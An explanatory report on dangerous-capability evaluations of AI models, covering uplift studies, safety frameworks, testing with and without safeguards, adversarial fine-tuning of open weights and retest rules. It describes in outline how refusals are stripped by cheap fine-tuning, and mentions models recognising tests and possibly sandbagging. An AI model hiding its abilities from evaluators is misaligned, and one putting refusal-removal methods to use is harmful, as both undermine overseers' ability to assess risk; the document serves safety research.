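# Dangerous-capability evaluations of AI systems: which models to test, and what to do when a threshold is crossed

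## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and how promises came to be attached to them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would materially help cause severe harm. The usual subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before releasing a new one, sometimes with outside evaluators, and use the results to decide whether to release it and with what protections. Since 2023, several of these companies have published promises about what they will do if a test finds a dangerous capability.

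Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and non-profits. They were concerned about harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and named nine capabilities to look for. Some could cause harm directly, such as exploiting software flaws, helping to build a weapon or manipulating people. Others would make a model harder to control, such as detecting when someone is testing it, or copying itself to outside servers and earning the money to keep running there.

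### Ability and inclination

A developer can use an uplift study to find out whether its new model could help a person with a basic science education make a known disease agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, defines an uplift study as a comparison of how people perform on a task with an AI model and with some baseline, such as the internet alone. In a simple version, the evaluators recruit novices, give half of them a web browser and the other half a browser plus the model, and set everyone the same harmless stand-in for the real task. If, to use illustrative numbers, one in ten succeeds without the model and three in ten succeed with it, the uplift is twenty percentage points, but the experiment doesn't determine whether that is too much.

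Uplift studies take people and time, so developers combine them with tests that need less of both. In some, biology experts write long-form questions and evaluators compare the model's answers with those of specialists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research non-profit that evaluates advanced models, describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials with novices, a measure of how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and LAB-Bench, a public set of biology problems.

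How much risk a model appears to add depends on the baseline. OpenAI's biology threshold, as quoted by METR, concerns the help a model gives a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. A developer could instead measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that already posed by other available AI systems and technologies. By that measure, each new model may seem to add little risk, even if the total increase over successive models is large.

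Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished them from alignment evaluations, which test what a model is inclined to do, such as whether it pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, resists shutdown, or holds out against malicious users who try to get at its dangerous abilities. Because refusing is an inclination, a model that could answer questions about pathogens but declines them all will score close to zero on a careless capability test, and anyone who gets around the refusals can use that ability. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do through better prompts, tools or further training.

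The two kinds of test also call for different evidence. A single success shows that an ability exists, whereas evidence about inclination has to hold across a very wide range of situations, so Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build. Failure on a capability test is much weaker evidence that an ability is absent. OpenAI's GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers discovered that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step significantly improved its performance. Models may also behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release.

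Because it is hard to vouch for a model's inclinations, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. Capability tests assess whether the model has those abilities, and the developer then has to show that its protections deal with both risks.

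### One name, many systems

A single model name on a test report usually covers several systems, which can differ in ability. Bengio and colleagues explain how these systems come about.

Development starts with pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights using an enormous body of text and other data. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to act as a polite assistant or to refuse requests.

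Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change what it does. They use fine-tuning to add skill, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, and to teach the model to refuse some requests. They typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied, so there may be many intermediate versions. The final version can be more capable than the base model but also refuse far more often.

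The developer then builds a system around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other applications. Some additions extend what the model can do, such as "scaffolding", software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. Others restrict it, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers. Filters and refusals are both safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a capable model. Other safeguards include limits on access, monitoring of users and protection of the weights against theft.

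A developer's own staff or systems are often the first to use a model. This is called internal deployment, whether or not the model is ever sold, and outsiders know little about it. Public release may then happen in steps. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" in the summer of 2026, at the request of the US government, to allow time to assess the model's capabilities, and opened it to everyone on 9 July. Other developers publish their models' weights. After that, no one can recall the model, and anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune it, including to remove its refusals.

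Developers keep changing a model after its release. They fine-tune it further, connect it to new sources of data and give it more computing power for each answer. Changes that make a finished model more capable are called post-training enhancements. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from work after pre-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more training data. A test result therefore goes out of date faster than it used to, even when the product's name stays the same.

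Which of these systems matters depends on whom one is worried about. An ordinary customer uses the finished product with its filters on, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model without filters and undo its refusals with some further training. Testing only the product therefore tells a developer very little about what the thief could do. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues recommended evaluating models throughout development, because results from the end of the process would probably reveal little about the base model, especially after fine-tuning for safety. They wanted tests both with and without tools and filters, and new tests before any update that could raise the risk. They suggested that even internal use might call for testing first, since a coding assistant, for example, could insert subtle vulnerabilities into its own developer's software.

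### From results to promises

The 2023 paper was less definite about what should follow a bad result. Shevlane and colleagues thought that sufficiently worrying findings should lead a developer to delay or pause a training run. The developer might then study the cause, change its training methods or settle for a smaller model. They also advised companies not to promise customers or investors firm release dates, so that the companies would remain free to hold a model back. But they did not say how bad a result had to be to justify these steps, and left developers to write internal policies for "responding appropriately" to results.

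The policies that followed rest on two ideas, capability thresholds and if-then commitments. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must have stronger protections in place. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set one threshold at the point where a model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An if-then commitment attaches a consequence to the threshold. If a model can do X, the developer will have Y in place or stop. In Bengio and colleagues' example, X is giving novices meaningful help with such weapons, and Y is tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring.

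If-then promises are attractive because people who disagree about when, or whether, a dangerous ability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. They also require little until then. Their weakness is that somebody has to decide whether the condition has been met, and in practice that is usually the company with a finished model waiting to go on sale.

METR dates the concept to its own work in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, and METR's *Published company policies* lists it as version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework by the end of the year. Also in 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended much the same approach to the whole industry: specify thresholds in advance, commit to particular protections at each, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if those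 protections are missing.

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments turned this into a joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy that links thresholds to tests and protections, by the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. In the strongest clause, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if protections could not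 keep the risk below the threshold.

The promise to halt is a striking one for a company to sign, but the surrounding text leaves the companies discretion. They set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change their approach so long as they explain the change publicly. The commitments were also voluntary. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the promise but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

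### Twelve frameworks

Four more companies joined later, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. Twelve have published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had not (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI), while IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind. The count was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of these policies. The count excludes some work by other organizations, such as the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI issued in July 2026 (cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026).

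The twelve frameworks are similar. The dangers they most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. In a December 2025 survey, METR broke the frameworks down into nine elements and counted how many frameworks contain each one.

| Element | Frameworks containing it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Protections on deployment | 12 |
| Oversight and accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
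| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities in tests | 7 |

A test's value depends most on the elements at the bottom of the table. Five developers (Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA) did not say they would try to bring out a model's full abilities when testing it, and without that effort a reassuring result means little. Four (Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI) set no conditions for halting development, although all four had signed the Seoul text, which included a promise not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain. METR's count records only whether an element is present, not how firm the wording is. The wording varies. xAI and Magic, for example, rely heavily on benchmark scores, while most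 of the others describe thresholds in words. The count also covers the policies only as they stood at the time, and Anthropic, for one, has since changed its promise to pause.

Outside reviewers have been sceptical of the frameworks. Bengio and colleagues call them the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies currently use, but consider their effectiveness uncertain because outsiders have little information on whether companies comply and there are no standardised external audits. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority.

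Another worry is that revisions tend to weaken these frameworks. Zhu traced 710 individual commitments from one version of a framework to the next and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Language models did much of the coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentage may be off, but the imbalance is large. The weakening matters more now that the European Union and California have given these documents legal force.

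Whether this testing protects anyone depends on which of the many systems behind a single name evaluators test, and on what the developer commits to doing when a model crosses a threshold. Evaluators who pick the wrong system may miss the danger, and the test will change nothing if nobody has agreed on a consequence beforehand.

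## Which version of a model to test

When a released model scores near zero on dangerous questions, it may lack the knowledge or be refusing to answer. To find out which, the developer usually has to test more than one version of the model.

### How refusals hide ability

On a test made up of harmful questions, a model succeeds only if it agrees to answer and then answers correctly:

apparent success = chance of complying × chance of being right when complying

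Suppose a model complies with only 15% of requests but is right 72% of the time when it answers. Its apparent success rate is 0.15 × 0.72, or about 11%, the same as that of a model that answers everything and gets 11% right. The two are about equally useful to someone typing questions into a website. But if a thief copied the weights and trained away the refusals, the first model would be right close to 72% of the time and the second still only 11%, a difference that can't be inferred from the original scores alone.

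The figure can also mislead about ordinary users, because they can ask again. If every rephrasing had an independent 15% chance of getting an answer, ten attempts would produce at least one answer about 80% of the time. Real refusals are probably less random, but many tests don't allow for retries. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 study of terrorist misuse by CTC West Point, a research centre at the US military academy, put single questions to 27 models, with no follow-up and no retry after a refusal. The study describes all its figures as lower bounds.

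Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a research non-profit, applied the same multiplication to real models in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* to measure how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. They estimated one factor, accuracy, using WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are harmless enough for models to rarely refuse them. They estimated the other, compliance, by generating about 1,100 openly harmful questions and using another model to judge whether each response complied. They then removed the refusals, in one method by further training the models on just 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers.

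Most of the original models in Meta's Llama-3 family complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology questions, while the versions stripped of refusals complied with up to 95%. Stripping barely changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest (guessing would give 25%). The product of compliance and accuracy therefore stayed below 5% for most of the original models, whatever their size, but rose with size in the stripped versions. A developer who tracked this product only for the released versions would have seen almost no difference between models that differed greatly in knowledge. These models date from 2024, and the product is a rough proxy, since a model may do worse on real weapons questions than on harmless ones about the same science.

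The effect is at least as visible in newer models. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 430 tasks based on known software vulnerabilities. Each task had three stages, from explaining the flaw to writing a working attack. Five of the seven closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, refused every request the researchers classed as risky. The three open-weight models rarely refused and succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check.

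Closed models were the stronger attackers when government testers ran them with some safeguards switched off, although those refusals made closed models look weaker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, compares closed American models with Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was about to publish. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. The two studies used different tasks and different selections of models, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the apparent ranking of open and closed models depended heavily on whether the safeguards were on.

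### What a low score means for each version

Developers can choose among five versions of a model to test. One is a model with tools, which can be added to any of the other four versions but change results enough to justify a separate row.

| Version tested | What a low score shows | What it leaves open | Threat it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Little, unless the test suits a model that only continues text | What later training will add | Theft or publication of early weights |
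| Helpful-only model | The model lacks the ability, given the effort the testers made | What specialised training or better tools could add | Successful jailbreaks; thieves who only remove refusals |
| Released model with safeguards | The safeguards held, or the model lacks the ability | Which of the two it was | Ordinary users; jailbreaks, if the testers try them |
| Model with tools | These tools and this budget were not enough | Better software, more attempts | Anyone who can run the model as an agent |
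| Model fine-tuned by an adversary | An attacker of similar skill and means would probably fail too | Better data, more money, later methods | Published weights; stolen weights |

A base model continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so it can fail a test just because it doesn't answer in the expected form. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem with a scoring method that Dombrowski and colleagues used to deal with refusals. They compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the start of its answer, and counted the most probable letter instead of reading the reply. This method works only for multiple-choice questions and gives little evidence of whether the model could guide someone through a long procedure. The best reasons to test a base model are to get an early warning during development and to learn what a thief would get by stealing the weights at that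 stage.

Helpful-only models avoid both problems, because they follow instructions and don't refuse harmful ones. Developers often have to make one specially. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company may teach skills and refusals at the same stage of training, leaving no earlier version with all of the skills and none of the refusals. A low score from a good helpful-only model is strong evidence of low capability, since refusal can't explain it. Testing such a model also gives an idea of what a user could obtain if a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals) worked perfectly.

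Labeling a model "helpful-only" doesn't guarantee a good test. Anthropic described the versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that it tested as "low-refusal" without defining the term, and Meta reported tests "without guardrails" on models that still refused some requests. Removing refusals can also damage a model. Dombrowski and colleagues found that versions they had fine-tuned to comply typically did 10 to 30 percentage points worse on harmless trivia questions. Editing the weights directly to suppress the internal signal associated with refusing caused very little loss. A developer who makes a helpful-only model carelessly could therefore mistake a damaged model's low score for a lack of dangerous knowledge.

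Testing the released model, with its refusals and filters in place, is the right way to find out what ordinary users can get from it. It is also the only one of these tests that measures how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users. In *CyberDualEval*, the five closed models that refused every risky request also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. However, a low score doesn't show that determined attackers would fail with jailbreaks the testers didn't try. Some paying customers can also change the model without stealing it. Bowen and colleagues considered it trivial to remove the safeguards from two versions of Gemini 1.5 because Google, at the time, let customers fine-tune those versions with no restrictions on the training data.

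Tools can make a large difference or almost none. OpenAI's researchers found that web browsing substantially improved results on biology tests, but when they trained a model for hacking challenges, browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. The number of attempts also matters. In an attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, within a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would be harder to attack.

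### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Testing a single version of a model can't answer every question. Bowen and colleagues concluded that companies should publish two sets of results, "pre-mitigation" results from a model that doesn't refuse and "post-mitigation" results from the model with its safeguards.

They argue that the decision should depend on both results. If a model has no dangerous ability, it may be safe to publish even if it seldom refuses, although weak refusals would be a warning for the company's next, more capable model. If it has the ability but refuses reliably, the company might offer it through its own servers but should keep the weights secure and unpublished. If it has the ability and seldom refuses, the company needs better safeguards before deploying it in any form.

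They tried this on four models, all long since replaced: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge from about 400 of the harmless WMDP chemistry questions. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send, and kept the 39 that an automated filter classed as unsafe. The last column below is the product of the two results.

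| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | 7–11% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | 35–38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | 6–8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | 5–7% |

o1 is close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when judged by the product alone, but it scored 15 to 20 points higher on the underlying chemistry. If thieves had stolen both models' weights, the theft of o1 would therefore have been more worrying. GPT-4o had about as much knowledge as o1 but complied several times as often.

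The results depend on a small sample and on limits the researchers chose. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 10% to 15% amounts to four to six answers. With limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any deployment, o1 might be acceptable on OpenAI's own servers, and the other two might be safe even to publish. With an accuracy limit of 80%, none of the four would count as dangerous. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a later summary by the same researchers, calls the 60% and 20% limits arbitrary. The study is a useful demonstration of the method, but it can't settle whether any of the four models was safe.

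One objection to reporting results both with and without safeguards is that a company needs only one good argument for safety. If a model can't do anything dangerous, its refusal rate seems irrelevant. Bowen and colleagues reply that the company will need working refusals once a later model does have the ability, and should find out beforehand whether it can build them. They also concede that a helpful-only version is worth stealing, and recommend strict limits on who can use it. The case for testing without safeguards is stronger than the case for testing with them, because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, and a developer that tests only the finished product could fail to notice that its model has crossed one.

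By early 2025, OpenAI had published results for o1 from both low-refusal versions and versions with safeguards on. Anthropic had published only results from low-refusal versions, and Google only results with safeguards on. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to the public products. By July 2026, the British and American testers had better access, with "system-level" safeguards switched off. This removes the filters around a model but not necessarily the refusals trained into it. The testers reported that it reduced refusals but did not eliminate them.

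### Fine-tuning a model as an attacker would

Testing a helpful-only model shows what an attacker could do after removing the refusals. An attacker with the weights and enough money could also train the model to be better at the dangerous task itself. OpenAI had to consider this in 2025, when it was preparing to publish the weights of its two gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

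Researchers first used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the behaviour the trainer wants, to make gpt-oss comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while it worked, using public and internal questions. They added laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another OpenAI model, because gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding such errors. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line and a web browser, and the researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

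The researchers mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" threshold in its safety framework. For biology, that threshold concerns help to novices. The researchers reasoned that if the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was below High too. For biology they used a helpful-only version of o3, so that refusals wouldn't distort the result. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) to see how much it would add to what anyone could already download.

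The biology results show why the choice of version matters. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. Across OpenAI's four biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

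The extra training did very little to improve cybersecurity performance. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The fine-tuned version improved slightly on professional-level challenges, by less than the margin of error, and still scored below o3. No model succeeded in any of the five simulated networks without hints.

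OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025, and the researchers say their findings contributed to that decision.

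This was a far more demanding test than checking how often the released model refused, which was the usual practice for open-weight models at the time. The conclusion depends on OpenAI's earlier rating of o3, and the company had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology only weeks before. The researchers used fairly simple tools, and they didn't try restoring the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's pre-training data, which might help an attacker. They left out the automation of AI research because the model was nowhere near High and a little more training would be unlikely to change that. They also didn't fine-tune the competing open-weight models. This omission makes the release look riskier than it was, because the researchers probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models.

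Work from 2026 mostly supports the method, and suggests that part of the attack is much cheaper than OpenAI's assumed budget. *Kimi K2.5*, a machine-written digest of an independent safety evaluation, covers an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in January 2026. One tester cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% while keeping its core abilities, using less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. The digest is a weak source for exact numbers, but they are consistent with how little data Dombrowski and colleagues needed. A seven-figure budget is therefore relevant to adding skills rather than to removing refusals, which a hobbyist could do.

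Some open-weight developers have adopted the idea. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls adversarial fine-tuning tests a necessary step before publishing weights. The framework comes from Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. It recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, not by how it behaves on release. This is a guideline, and any particular developer may not follow it.

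Defences against fine-tuning need the same kind of test. Developers can try to train a model so that its safeguards survive further training, or remove dangerous material from the pre-training data so that the model never learns it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that safeguards trained into a model erode as an attacker keeps training, so a tester who stops early may record a success that wouldn't last. Filtering the data seems to hold up better. But when Britain's AI Security Institute tested filtering on protein models, it found the method effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, 2026). Specialised biology models like these often have open weights. For them, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assumes an attacker who fine-tunes the model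 on public biological data or extracts information from its internal workings.

### How much elicitation is enough

Testers can always try another prompt, another tool or another week of training, so they need a rule for when to stop. The usual rule is to try as hard as a likely attacker would. OpenAI's model card, for example, recommends testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

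Which version to test depends on who can access the model. Tse and colleagues describe four levels of attacker: ordinary users with published jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. For a closed model, testers can consider separately what customers could do and what a thief could do. Published weights are available to all four groups at once, and a professional team can remove the safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download. A developer who plans to publish weights therefore has to test what the most capable attacker it considers realistic could do with the model, even if it is mainly worried about amateurs.

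"Likely attacker" is still open to wide interpretation. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that evaluators specify six things about the attacker before they begin: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He compares this to medical trials, in which researchers commit to a plan of analysis before they see the data. Writing the assumptions down in advance would make it harder for a company to decide, after a worrying result, that the test's attacker was unrealistically capable.

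The attacker's situation can matter as much as the budget. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. Someone searching published code for flaws on a private computer could fail that many times, but someone trying to stay hidden inside a company's network probably couldn't. The same model might therefore count as dangerous for one kind of attack and not for the other.

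Testers can also check whether extra effort still raises the score. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the hacking results, including training on successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, and none added more than four percentage points. In biology, taking the most common answer from many attempts didn't help either. When several different methods stop raising the score, testers have some evidence that they are near the limit of what current techniques can get out of the model. All of this assumes that the model isn't deliberately underperforming in tests, which would make even a helpful-only score too low.

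The most serious objection is that a few testers working for a few weeks can't think of everything that the rest of the world will come up with later. For example, people were late to discover that GPT-3 performed better when it reasoned step by step. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

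Bowen and colleagues accept the premise but reply that developers should treat every result as a lower bound and keep a safety margin by raising the alarm well before a model reaches the threshold. For instance, if a developer thinks later tools and techniques might add 15 points to a score, it should act when a model is still 15 points short. They add that the objection strengthens the case for testing without safeguards, because a developer that can't foresee every attack needs to know how bad a successful one would be.

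The reply works reasonably well for a closed model. If someone discovers a better technique a year later, the developer can test again and tighten its safeguards. The reply is much weaker for published weights, which nobody can recall, because the margin has to cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as people use the model. Tse and colleagues therefore conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower measured score than a closed one. They leave the size of the difference to "holistic judgment", so two developers with identical test results could reasonably disagree about whether to publish.

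## When a changed model must be tested again

The developer of a closed model can test it again whenever someone finds a better technique. But a full round of tests takes time and skilled people, and most models change too often for developers to run one after every change. Developers therefore need a rule for when a changed model must be tested again.

Several post-training enhancements make test results go out of date, but only fine-tuning has to change the model's weights. New tools, more computing time for each answer and the products that customers build around a model can all leave its weights unchanged, so the model in use can have quite different abilities from the one tested, even if their files are identical.

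### How much a finished model can improve

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put these gains on a single scale. Ten more points on a maths test may mean more or less than ten more points on a quiz, so they converted each gain into the extra training that would have produced it:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

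Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same score without the enhancement. For example, Toolformer was a model with 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on some tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain from the tools was more than 20 on those tests.

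| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent software (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
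| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved a model's performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They cited an estimate of $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4. Fine-tuning that cost 0.1% of that would come to $50,000, which many more people can afford.

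These figures are rough and describe the techniques of 2023. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the published results they used often allowed only a lower limit on the gain. The gains are also mostly narrow. For example, a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else. Gains from different enhancements cannot simply be multiplied together, either. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up analysis, lists how well enhancements combine among the main open questions and recommends measuring their effect on dangerous capabilities directly.

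The clearest newer evidence comes from *More compute, more capability* (2026), in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the same models increasingly large token budgets. One of its measures was the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. On hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

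Success rates in AISI's hacking tests rose by about the same amount each time the institute doubled the token budget. A tester who stops at 2.5 million tokens instead of 50 million therefore misses a little over four of these increases. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. Old results are therefore likely to go out of date faster for cybersecurity than for written advice. This can happen even if the developer changes nothing, because more people can afford larger budgets as tokens get cheaper.

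The evidence on scaffolding is more mixed. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) reports that running three copies of a small model together, one doing the work, one summarising and one correcting mistakes, roughly doubled the model's score on AppWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, though only to 8.9%. Stronger models may need less of this help. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesises that developers now train models to do the planning and error recovery that scaffolding used to supply. If so, a new scaffold is a weaker reason to retest a leading model than it was in 2023.

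Fine-tuning can produce large but uneven gains. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents fine-tuned base models without human help. The best agent raised scores on function calling, the skill of passing correct instructions to other software, from 1.5% to 75.9%. But almost all the models they trained scored below chance on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Someone who checked only the GPQA scores would have missed the improvement in function calling.

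### Growth in effective compute

Anthropic's 2024 policy had the most fully specified retest rule of its time. It required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Effective compute is training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both counts as a fourfold rise.

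Few other companies were as exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 100% for how it specified the frequency of evaluations. Naver, the South Korean internet company, got 90% for testing every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.

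Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before they start training, so a trigger based on computation lets them schedule the tests in advance. Efficiency is much harder to estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares an older estimate with a new one. In the older estimate, the computation needed to pre-train a model of a given ability fell about threefold each year. In the new one, which includes post-training, the computation needed to match a level that others have already reached fell 16- to 60-fold a year.

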